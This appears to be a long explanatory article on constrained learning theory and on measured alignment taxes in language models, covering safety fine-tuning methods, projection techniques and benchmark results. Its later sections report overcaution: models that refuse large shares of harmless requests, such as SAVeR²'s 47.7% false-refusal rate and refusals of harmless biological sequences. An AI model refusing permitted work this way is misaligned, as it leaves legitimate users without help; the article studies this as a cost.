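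Now the hospital also requires that the program miss at most 10% of the children who need an operation. Chamon and Ribeiro call a class PACC learnable (the second C stands for "constrained") if a learner can, again with probability 1 − δ, find a rule that is within ε of the best permitted rule and exceeds each limit by at most ε. They prove that a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is PAC learnable, and that the number of examples needed is of the same order.

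A learner that can handle requirements can also handle a problem without any, which proves one direction. To prove the other, suppose the hospital considers only the rules that meet the requirement on the past scans and picks the one with the fewest mistakes. Observed rates are close to true rates for every rule, so a rule that misses 10% of the children's cases in the past scans will miss at most 10% plus ε in future.

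### When the best rule is exactly at the limit

This argument shows that the chosen rule is nearly safe, but not that it is nearly the best. Suppose rule A has an error rate of 6% and misses exactly 10% of the children's cases, while rule B has an error rate of 12% and misses none. A is the best permitted rule, but in about half of all samples its observed miss rate is slightly above 10% by chance, and the hospital picks B. More scans make the excess smaller, but A still fails the test about half the time.

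In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021), Chamon, Paternain and colleagues construct a case with two requirements in which this happens on practically every sample. The method then always picks a rule with twice the loss of the best permitted one, even though the class contains only two rules and is PAC learnable. They conclude that the constrained version of the usual method is generally not a PACC learner, which contradicts part of the 2020 theorem.

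The rest of the theorem holds with a small change. If the hospital collects enough scans to bring every observed rate within ε/2 of the true one, it can loosen the limit on past scans to 10% plus ε/2. Rule A then passes, and the true rate of whichever rule the hospital picks is at most ε above 10%. Halving the error takes four times as many scans, but O-notation ignores constant factors. PAC and PACC learning are therefore still equivalent, and the number of examples does not depend on the Slater margin. Vaswani and colleagues also found no dependence on the margin when they relaxed feasibility.

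Chamon and colleagues consider loosening the limits but do not rely on it, because they use a stricter definition of success. They want the learner's loss to be close to the lowest loss among permitted rules, neither much higher nor much lower, and a rule that uses the extra room may have a lower loss than any permitted rule.

### What the number of examples leaves out

Under the theorem, each requirement needs the full number of examples, drawn from the cases it applies to. The hospital needs 5,200 scans of children who needed an operation. If these make up 2% of its records, it has to collect 260,000 scans. Chamon and colleagues point out that small groups can have too few examples for a learner to enforce a requirement about them. For other requirements, examples are easy to get. Researchers who want an image classifier to resist tampering can generate tampered images by computer.

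With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, a program that misses 15% of the children's cases still counts as a success. Keeping the excess over the limit to a tenth of a percentage point takes about 13 million examples, and allowing no excess makes the result depend on the Slater margin again.

Like the theorems about regret, this one uses the best permitted rule as its benchmark, so it does not measure how much performance is lost by imposing the requirement. Chamon and Ribeiro's experiments show such a loss. They trained a classifier of clothing images that was 93.5% accurate on ordinary images but misclassified every test image after a small, deliberate distortion. When they required good performance on distorted images, the classifier became more robust but less accurate on ordinary ones, and the loss of accuracy grew with the size of the distortions.

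Finally, the theorem assumes that someone can find the best rule that meets the requirements on the data. For a neural network, finding any rule that meets them may be hard.

### Training on a weighted sum

Chamon and Ribeiro therefore also analyse a practical version of the Lagrangian method described earlier. It trains the program to minimise its loss plus, for each limit, a weight times the excess over that limit. The method then adjusts the weights after each round of training.

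For any fixed weights, the lowest weighted sum is at most the loss of the best permitted rule, because a permitted rule's penalty is zero or less. The dual problem is to find the weights that make this lower bound as high as possible. In a convex problem with some slack, the highest lower bound equals the best permitted loss, and the weights that achieve it are the dual variables.

Without convexity, the highest lower bound can fall below the best permitted error rate. Suppose the hospital lowers its limit from 10% to 5%, so that only rule B is permitted and the best permitted error rate is 12%. With a weight of w, rule A scores 6 + 5w and rule B scores 12 − 5w. The lower bound is highest at w = 0.6, where both rules score 9. This is 3 points below the best permitted error rate, and the difference is called the duality gap. Choosing between the two rules by coin toss also gives an error rate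 of 9%, and misses 5% of the children's cases on average.

A richer class can close the gap. It might contain a rule that applies A to half of the scans and B to the rest, dividing them by some detail unrelated to the illness. The practical result relies on a similar idea. It assumes a large convex class of functions and a neural network that can come within ν of any of them. The method is then "near-PACC", meaning that its loss may exceed the best permitted loss by ε plus a fixed amount

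ε₀ = (1 + sum of the dual variables) × M × ν.

M bounds how fast the losses change with the program's output. The dual variables are those of a slightly stricter problem, in which every limit is lower by Mν. More data do not reduce ε₀, but ε₀ affects neither the number of examples needed nor the excess over the limits.

The Slater margin reappears here, because the dual variables can be as large as the highest possible loss divided by the slack. For losses between 0 and 1, M = 1 and ν = 0.01:

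| Slater margin (ρ) | Slack in the stricter problem | Largest possible sum of dual variables | Largest possible ε₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.51 |

The true values may be much lower. Chamon and Ribeiro note that the dual variables are hard to evaluate and that standard estimates are often too loose to be informative. A larger network reduces ν, but it also tends to have a higher VC dimension and so needs more data.

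The method also assumes that training always comes close to the lowest weighted sum. In the experiments, Chamon and Ribeiro adjusted the weights after each pass through the data instead of waiting for training to finish. Their convergence theorem does not cover this shortcut, but it worked well. In one test, a small network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Reversing a person's recorded gender would have changed about 8% of the predictions when the network was trained without a constraint, and less than 1% when it was trained with one.

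The 2021 paper extends the theory to non-convex losses, such as error rates. Its bound multiplies both ν and the sampling error by Δ, the sum of the dual variables. An error of e in an observed miss rate can shift the apparent optimum by Δe, so estimating the best permitted loss to a given accuracy can take (1 + Δ)² times as many examples. That is 25 times as many for Δ = 4 and about 2,600 times for Δ = 50. Chamon and colleagues describe constrained learning as "not considerably harder" than PAC learning under mild conditions, which is accurate only if Δ is small.

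### Which distributions the guarantees cover

In PAC learning, one number of examples must be enough for every distribution. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, argue that earlier results on constrained learning do not guarantee this, even where their definitions require it. Those results assume Slater's condition, which requires a rule with slack, and whether one exists depends on the patients. The same class may contain many rules that keep the miss rate well below 5% at one hospital but none that do so at another, where children's scans are harder to read. Slater's condition therefore excludes some distributions without specifying which. It also allows margins as different as 0.3 and 0.001, which may require very different amounts of data.

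Rahimi and colleagues instead use "universal" learnability, in which the number of examples may depend on the distributions. Their objection concerns methods that use weighted sums. The basic equivalence between PAC and PACC learning, with loosened limits, does not require a margin.

Their own method removes the error due to limited richness. It searches a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the kind of function space SafeOpt uses, and raises the limit on the norm as the data grow. Because the space is rich enough to approximate practically any function, the estimate of the best permitted loss converges to the true value. Under one further condition, the number of examples grows like 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is 100 million instead of 10,000, ignoring everything else in the bound. The largest term also grows like 1/ρ⁴ when the margin is narrow. This is only partly due to the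 constraints, since Rahimi and colleagues prove that in a space this rich, no single number of examples is enough for every distribution even without constraints.

Training can estimate the best permitted loss without finding a rule that achieves it. With the limit at 5% and a weight of 0.6, rules A and B have the same weighted sum, so training could return either. The dual solution is consistent with an average miss rate of 5%, but A misses 10% and B misses none. Rahimi and colleagues define a "closure–realization gap", which measures how far the constraint values consistent with the dual solution can be from those of any rule that minimises the weighted sum. In this example the gap is 5 percentage points, which is also how far A exceeds the limit.

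If all the minimisers have the same constraint values, the gap is zero and the learner can reach any accuracy with enough data. Otherwise, the final rule may exceed the limit by as much as the gap, however much data the learner has. Rahimi and colleagues construct a problem with a gap of 1/4 that meets all their assumptions, and show that their learner can exceed the limit by 1/4. A rule that switched between the competing solutions would avoid the violation, but functions in the kernel space are too smooth to switch abruptly. The 2021 theorem avoids this difficulty only because it guarantees that at least one minimiser is good, without providing a way to find it.

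The feasibility result also requires assuming that the minimisers found on the data approach the true ones. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that this is the one assumption "a reader is entitled to be suspicious of". They give a general test for it, but the test works only when the gap is zero.

### From the average to every case

A model can meet a limit on its average miss rate and still fail seriously for some patients, as with the clinic's limit on average side effects. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies pointwise constraints, which must hold for almost every case.

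The 2020 theorem covers such constraints, but it allows the final rule to break them in a fraction ε of cases. Boero and colleagues keep this tolerance and also require the learner's loss to be neither much higher nor much lower than the lowest loss the constraints permit. They show that this can take far more data, even when observed averages converge quickly.

In the terms of a clinic, their example is as follows. The clinic gives every patient the same dose θ, wants it to be as close as possible to 1, and has a loss of (θ − 1)². Each patient can tolerate a dose of up to x, and the clinic must not exceed anyone's tolerance. If tolerances go all the way down to 0, the only permitted dose is 0, with a loss of 1. The clinic does not know this, so it uses the lowest tolerance among the patients it has seen. The table compares evenly spread tolerances with a case in which the share of patients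 below x falls like e^(−1/x) near zero:

| Patients seen | Even spread: dose | Even spread: loss | Rare low tolerance: dose | Rare low tolerance: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1.000 | 0.07 | 0.86 |

In every row, the dose is too high for only about one future patient in 1,000 or one in a million, so the clinic nearly satisfies the constraint. But when low tolerance is rare, the clinic ignores the few patients who would need a lower dose, so its loss is well below the minimum the constraint permits. Other distributions make convergence even slower.

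With pointwise constraints, each example has its own weight, which reflects how much the constraint affects the optimum at that point relative to how often such cases occur. Boero and colleagues prove that the dual problem is learnable if no weight exceeds some number γ. The sampling error from the constraint is multiplied by γ. In the dosing example, all the weight falls on patients with zero tolerance, whom the clinic practically never sees, so no such γ exists.

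They suggest capping the weights at γ, which is equivalent to allowing violations of the constraint with a penalty of γ per unit of excess. The problem then becomes learnable, but only because the constraint is relaxed where it is hardest to satisfy, which may be in the cases it was meant to protect.

The constraint can still be useful with the cap. In an experiment, a network predicted whether a team of AI agents would solve a programming task. The training data contained many tasks from one benchmark, MBPP, and few from another, HumanEval. Compared with ordinary training, the capped method improved accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0% and reduced it on MBPP by 0.7%, in relative terms. But the loss on MBPP, which the network was trained to minimise, rose by 41.1%, so the harm to MBPP looks small only if one measures accuracy.

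### Language models trained with weighted constraints

Developers can use the same approach to make language models safer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The language model then learns to give high-reward answers while staying close to a reference model. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a separate learned score for harm and limits its average. It alternately updates the language model and the weight on the limit.

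According to Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, methods that alternate in this way are often unstable and need a lot of computation, because every change of weight gives the language model a new objective. They find the right weight before training starts. If λ is the weight on safety and β controls how far the model may move from the reference, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by

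exp((reward + λ × safety score)/β),

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A sample of scored answers from the reference model is therefore enough to estimate the effect of any λ.

Suppose the reference model gives a risky answer and a cautious one equally often. The risky answer has 1 more unit of reward, the cautious one has 1 more unit of safety, and β is 1. Training on reward alone would reduce the share of cautious answers to 27%. If the developer wants 70%, the formula gives a safety weight of λ = 1.85. The language model then needs to be trained only once, with that weight, which saves computation. The developer can also reuse the scored answers to find the weight for a different limit. None of this reduces the reward lost by imposing the limit, which here averages 0.43 units per answer compared with training on reward alone.

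The theory assumes a positive Slater margin. In the example, a target of 99% cautious answers needs a weight of 5.6, and no finite weight achieves 100%. The theory also assumes that the safety scores are bounded and, if there are several constraints, that none is redundant. It has no counterpart to the richness parameter ν because it optimises over all possible policies. A real network can represent only some of these policies, and training may not find the best of those.

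Huang and colleagues checked some of these conditions on 7-billion-parameter models. They drew 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the published cost model from Safe RLHF, which they treated as the true measure of safety. The scores appeared to be bounded, the dual function had the required shape near its minimum, and the search for λ converged quickly for several safety targets. Because λ settled at a finite value for each target, some way of choosing among the sampled answers must exceed that target, which supports the assumption of a positive margin.

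This check provides weaker evidence about richness, because the ideal policy can pick the safest of 128 answers to every prompt, and a trained network may not be able to. Huang and colleagues also report that their calculations effectively predicted how much safer their trained models became, which is indirect evidence that the networks were rich enough for these targets.

The requirement still applies to an average over prompts, so very safe answers to harmless questions can offset harmful answers to dangerous ones. Boero and colleagues describe a pointwise alternative for fine-tuning, in which the model must give a correct response with at least a chosen probability for almost every new example, while staying as close as possible to the reference model on other data. If developers applied this to safety, each prompt would have its own weight, and the largest weights would probably fall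 on dangerous prompts that are rare in the training data.

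## Measured alignment taxes and methods that promise none

A developer who knows the reward and safety score of every possible answer can easily calculate how much reward a stricter safety limit would sacrifice. Nobody has a list of scores like this for a language model's ability to do mathematics or write code, so researchers test a model before and after safety training and call the drop in its scores an alignment tax.

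The term "alignment tax" originally had a wider meaning. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces it to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano was describing a possible tension between an AI that reliably tries to do what people want and one that is competent. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* uses the broad sense, which counts time and compute as part of the tax. It describes two extremes, one where there is no tax and so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and one where aligning the system removes all of its performance.

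Many papers on language models use only the narrow sense. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". That definition rules out a tax of zero, although whether the tax can be zero is an empirical question.

Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates lost performance from development costs and delay. He suggests measuring lost performance by the extra compute a model needs to regain its old score. If it has to try every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four tries on a tenth of the tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times as much compute, a tax of 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which counts the first try as an extra.)

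Leike roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of this expense would have been similar for a model ten times larger or smaller, so it resembles the one-time loss in conservative exploration. The work caused a delay of about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do it in three.

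The tax a developer can bear depends on what the AI is used for. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. But suppose a company uses AI for alignment research, and the compute for this would cost 1% as much as developing a new system without the tax. A 1,000% tax would raise that figure only to 11%.

### Early measurements and model averaging

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation. According to Leike, mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the fine-tuning recovered most, but not all, of the loss.

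Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF lowered their small models' scores on a wide range of tests, while their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored as well as before or better.

Lin and colleagues made the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies they tried, the best was model averaging, which sets each weight to a value between its values before and after RLHF.

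In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show what averaging gives up. They gave Llama-3.1-8B two rounds of safety training, which raised its score for resisting harmful requests on StrongReject from 57 to 99.9 but lowered its score for following precise instructions on IFEval from 67 to 43. The averaged model scored 83 on StrongReject and 62 on IFEval. It kept about 62% of the safety gain with 22% of the loss in instruction following, which is a good trade-off for a developer who can accept a StrongReject score of 83.

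### The tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models, each with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of refusals for five passes. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!" In the other, SafeChain, the model reasons at length before refusing.

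The table gives each model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, followed by the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions to which it gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 60.4 | 35.4 / 0.8 | 51.5 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 / 50.7 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 54.5 / 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 / 29.5 | 34.8 / 1.2 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

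Huang and colleagues also tested s1.1-32B on competition mathematics. Its average accuracy over three tests fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with SafeChain and to 32.5% with DirectRefusal, which is below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by about 0.24 points for each point by which it reduced harmful answers. DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers more, but it also lowered accuracy more for each point of reduction, by about 0.52 points.

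The results for SafeChain vary by model. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA without becoming safer, and it gave slightly more harmful answers than before. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point. A larger DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that training data do less damage when they resemble what the model would write anyway.

DirectRefusal may have taught the models to stop thinking too early, though the paper does not test this. Brevity is probably not the whole explanation, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter reasoning improved the trade-off. The safety training also contained no ordinary problems, so nothing in it trained a model to keep its skill at mathematics. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example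 answers, and note that reinforcement learning might give different results. The SafeChain paper had earlier reported that SafeChain could even improve reasoning on some tests.

### Removing the harmful part of each update

Training changes a model's weights in many small updates. Several recent methods are meant to remove the part of each safety update that would damage other abilities. Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, both at 0, and its error on general tasks is x + y²/2. The next safety update would raise x by 0.3 and y by 0.4, increasing the error by 0.38.

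At the starting point, the error rises in proportion to x and hardly changes if y moves a little, so a projection removes the change in x and keeps the change in y. The error now rises by only 0.08, because of the term y²/2. But the update also makes only 64% as much progress on safety, since part of that progress came from changing x.

If the next safety update is the same, deleting the change in x again would add another 0.24 to the error, because the error is now more sensitive to y. A new projection calculated at y = 0.4 lowers x by about 0.10 and raises y by 0.24. This adds only 0.03 to the error but makes 27% as much progress on safety as the full update.

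Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the problem in a way that explains this loss of progress. They ask for the safest model whose general performance falls by no more than a small tolerance. The constraint is on general ability, not on safety as in the theorems of earlier sections, so some of the cost can appear as less safety instead of lost reward.

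Projection assumes that the error changes linearly with the weights near their current values, so updates must be small and the projection must be recently computed. The reference data must represent the abilities the developer wants to keep. There must also be enough directions in which the weights can change without affecting those abilities. With two weights and two unrelated abilities to protect, no update would be possible.

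### Results of two projection methods

Niu and colleagues presented a method called NSPO at the ICLR conference in 2026. They run 1,000 general examples through the model and record the inputs K to each layer. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W, they allow only changes Δ to W for which ΔK = 0. The layer's output for those inputs then stays exactly the same, however large the change, because (W + Δ)K = WK.

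In practice, almost no direction is completely unused. Niu and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if a measure of its use (an eigenvalue of KKᵀ) is below 0.0005. Their proof that the model keeps its abilities assumes exact zeros, but their experiments use this cut-off. Increasing the reference set from 500 examples to 2,000 preserved general ability better but weakened safety, because it left fewer free directions.

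With the settings they chose, Niu and colleagues got good results on both safety and general ability. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 13.8% of HarmBench's requests before training and 0.5% after. None of its seven general scores fell by more than 0.04 points, and its score on olympiad problems rose from 37.8% to 39.0%. Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, but it lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with another model's. In the same comparison, Safe RLHF lowered Llama-3-8B's AlpacaEval score by 44 points and made it less safe on HarmBench.

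NSPO also saved time. It drops the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. That penalty slows training and pulls the model back towards its less safe behaviour. Each training step on Llama took 85 seconds, compared with 108 for the standard method with the penalty.

OGPSA, the method of Sun, Zhang and colleagues, protects far fewer directions. It computes the gradient of the model's loss on each of a few small reference sets and removes those directions from the safety update. In the main ablations they use two sets, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and 100–200 examples of each are enough.

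Their tests on Qwen2.5-7B agree with the two-weight example. Plain preference training lowered the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from 3.33% to 1.57%. The score was 3.35% when the projection was recalculated every five steps, but 1.50% when it was calculated only once. Protecting helpfulness alone left the score at 1.94%, so the choice of reference data mattered too.

The two rounds of safety training cut Llama's IFEval score from 67 to 43. With OGPSA the score was 58, which recovers about 60% of the loss. For Qwen, OGPSA recovered nearly all of a 12-point loss. Llama's score on WildChat, another safety test, was 46 with OGPSA and 59 without it, so some of the loss did move to safety. OGPSA also lengthened a supervised fine-tuning run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general data took longer, at 4 hours 5 minutes.

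The abstract reports that OGPSA raised Llama's average gain from 19.7% to 33.0%. This figure averages the percentage changes on ten tests, so it is sensitive to tests with very low scores. On SimpleQA, the model answered 0.28% of questions correctly without projection and 3.28% with it. Because the original model scored 1.90%, those 3 points count as a 158% gain and add 15.8 points to the average, more than the entire 13.3-point improvement. Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests, where the improvement in instruction following is much stronger evidence for the method.

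### SAVeR² and the remaining second-order loss

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reasoning model on safety tasks, mathematics and code at the same time. It uses projection to remove the conflicting part of a safety update when that update would hurt performance on the reasoning tasks, and leaves updates that would help unchanged.

Their abstract describes this as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". The theorem shows that the tax is at most

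(L/2) × the sum of the squared lengths of all updates,

where L limits how quickly the slope of reasoning performance can change. The increases of 0.08 and 0.03 in the two-weight example are losses of this kind. Making the updates half as long and taking twice as many would halve the bound, but it would also require twice as many training steps.

A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on five general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Scores on four of those tests improved or barely changed, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Without projection it would have fallen to 32.5%, so projection prevented only about a sixth of the loss. Projection helped more in mathematics, where accuracy was 93.1% with it and 90.6% without it. The general-test averages of the 1.5-billion and 14-billion models rose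 slightly, though the extra training in mathematics and code may account for that.

SAVeR² also made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests. The original model refused an average of 4.7% of them across three tests, while the SAVeR² version whose safety scores match those in the main comparison refused 47.7%. Sun, Liu and colleagues then added training on harmless requests that look suspicious, which reduced the rate to 22.3% but lowered safety scores by about 3 points. A model that refuses that many harmless requests is less useful, even if its mathematics scores are unchanged.

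### The tax as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, gives the trade-off a mathematical form. A language model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with d dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer and that moving it in another improves a given ability. If α is the angle between the two directions and training can move the point by at most B, the largest possible safety gain is

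ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²),

where ΔC is the change in ability. The graph of this equation is part of an ellipse.

In the two-weight example, the first safety update has a length of 0.5 and goes 0.3 in the direction that raises the error, so cos α = −0.3/0.5 = −0.6. For B = 1:

| Change in ability | Largest safety gain |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| +0.3 | 0.58 |

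The model can get 80% of the maximum safety gain without losing any ability. The next 14 percentage points reduce ability by 0.3 and the last 6 reduce it by another 0.3, so ability falls faster as the safety gain approaches its maximum. The 80% is higher than the 64% for the first projected update because the formula allows training to move the full distance B in the free direction.

Young defines the tax rate τ as cos²α when there is one ability, which is 0.36 here. The safety gain available without reducing ability is B√(1 − τ). Because τ is a square, it has the same value for an equally strong conflict or agreement. Young calls the trade-off unavoidable at α = 0, but the formula then gives ΔS = ΔC, so safety and ability rise together. The conflict is worst at 180°, when the two directions are opposite.

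When a model has several abilities, some of their overlap with safety may arise only because the model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. Young estimates that this adds about m/d to the tax rate for m unrelated abilities in d dimensions. With 100 abilities and 4,096 dimensions, that is 2.4%, which would still leave almost 99% of the safety gain free. This part of the tax would be smaller in larger models. Another part would remain at any size, because some abilities rely on the same skills as the harm. Young expects this kind of overlap for persuasive writing and chemistry but not for arithmetic or translation.

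Young does not test these predictions on a model. He notes that the theory is consistent with the earlier results on projection, but does not count them as evidence for it. One of the theory's implications fits the Llama measurements poorly. Averaging the weights from before and after training should move a model along a straight line, so the averaged model should keep the same share of the safety gain as of the loss. Llama kept 62% of the gain and 22% of the loss. This shows that the angle alone cannot predict a benchmark result, but it doesn't refute the theory, because test scores need not change in proportion to the internal representation.

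### Changing the data before fine-tuning

Another way to avoid damaging a finished model is to teach it good behaviour while it is still learning everything else. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). For some models, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a dangerous choice and behaves well.

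They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the one with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. In scenarios no one had written documents for, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models had the same further training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates in the first set of scenarios were 34% and 9%. Removing text about AI from the training data was less effective and left the original model's rate at 31%.

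Tice and colleagues describe the safety tax as "minimal" because the average of seven ability scores fell by at most 4 percentage points. The average started at 49%, so a 4-point drop is a relative loss of about 8%. The loss was also uneven across tests. In the model that had the documents throughout training, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on simple science questions and from 66% to 55% on questions about everyday physical situations. Adding documents only near the end of training reduced the average loss to 2 points, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53% to 47%.

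Other researchers had already tuned the ordinary training data to raise scores on several of the tests, so adding almost any other data might have caused similar losses. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat runs to see how much scores vary by chance.

### The case for a negative tax

People who reject the idea of a trade-off point out that alignment work has made language models far more useful. Before fine-tuning, a model merely continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Leike reports that people significantly preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. Most of OpenAI's customers also preferred InstructGPT to an unaligned model of similar size. Measured by customer preference,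 the tax was strongly negative, despite the lower scores on translation.

Opinions have long differed on how much safety reduces capability. Steven Byrnes argues in a 2021 LessWrong post that trade-offs between the two are inevitable, while a 2024 post on the site is titled "The case for a negative alignment tax".

One round of training can improve both a language model's safety and its abilities, although the theorems about constrained learning seem to support Byrnes. A constraint removes options, so it cannot improve the best achievable result, but a model before fine-tuning is rarely the best achievable for any purpose. BFPO, one of the methods that Niu and colleagues compare with their own, improved both in Llama-3-8B. It reduced harmful answers on HarmBench from 7.5% to 4.2% and raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.4% to 78.3%. Its training also included general data,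 which may explain the gain in mathematics. Young's formula allows for such cases as well, because a change that improves an ability can also move the model part of the way towards safety.

Much of the disagreement comes from what people count as alignment. Training a model to follow instructions gives customers something they will pay for, while training it to refuse dangerous requests mostly protects other people and can make it refuse legitimate requests too. Leike notes that his own example, the preference for InstructGPT, does not account for content restrictions. He mentions DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose stricter safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and became more widely used, though they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

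## What a measured loss near zero leaves out

A measured alignment tax near zero depends on several choices, and each of them resembles an assumption in the theorems about safe learning.

| In a theorem | In an experiment | How it can hide a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison policy | The reference checkpoint, usually the model before safety training | A weak reference makes the loss look small |
| Definition of violation | The safety test | An easy test passes models that are still unsafe |
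| Slater margin | How demanding the safety target is | A lenient target requires little change |
| Baseline policy | The trained model and labels that someone has already paid for | The tax does not include their price |
| Realizability | The assumption that test prompts resemble real use | Losses elsewhere go unmeasured |

This is only an analogy. Nobody has shown, for example, that a stricter safety target multiplies a language model's loss of accuracy by 1/ρ. Readers can use the table to look for missing costs, but not to calculate them.

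The first row can change the sign of a result. Suppose last year's model scores 60 on a mathematics test and this year's safety-trained model scores 62. The developer could report a gain of 2 points. But if the same training without the safety data would have produced a score of 66, the safety data lowered the score by 4 points.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Most capability benchmarks contain only questions that no model would refuse, so they are a poor measure of how often a model turns away legitimate users. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) changed the refusals in safety-training data to try to reduce false refusals, and scores on six standard benchmarks changed negligibly. The paper reasonably takes this as evidence that the changes don't harm other abilities. But if a model can become more or less willing to help without any change in those six scores, the scores can't measure the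 harm done by excessive refusal.

Tests for over-refusal use prompts that sound dangerous but are not. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses two such tests, with 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. A second language model labels each response as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. Because the XSTest sample is small, a model that refuses none of its 214 prompts could still refuse up to 1.4% of prompts of the same kind, at 95% confidence.

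A bigger problem is that these tests have become too easy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six production models on prompts from ten public collections and found that the classic over-refusal tests hardly distinguish current models any more. The same models still often decline other requests. Jordan wrote 60 questions asking for an opinion on which institution of some type deserves a particular criticism. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 sol gave a full answer 59% of the time, Claude Opus 5 29% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 4%. Jordan kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in screening, so these rates are not typical. Some developers may also prefer a model that avoids such accusations.

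Specialised work provides a clearer case. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening biological sequences for hazards, and counted how often they refused to engage with a sequence at all:

| Model | Refused, toxin sequences | Refused, harmless sequences | 95% interval, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 32.7–42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 4.2–9.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0–0% |

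Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 refused toxins at similar rates, with overlapping intervals, but Sonnet 5 refused almost six times as many harmless sequences. A biologist would notice that difference immediately, but a general test of over-refusal might miss it. The refusal rate for harmless requests isn't enough by itself to judge a model, since Haiku 4.5 also let every toxin through.

The measured loss also depends on how researchers count refusals. One of the two scoring conventions in *BioFirewall* leaves them out of the numerator and the denominator when calculating accuracy. Suppose a model refuses 376 of 1,000 harmless sequences and correctly clears the other 624. Its accuracy on harmless sequences is 100% under that convention and 62.4% if a refusal counts as a failure to help.

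### Lost calibration and variety

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because two models that choose the same answer get the same mark, even if one gives that answer a probability of 45% and the other gives it 99%.

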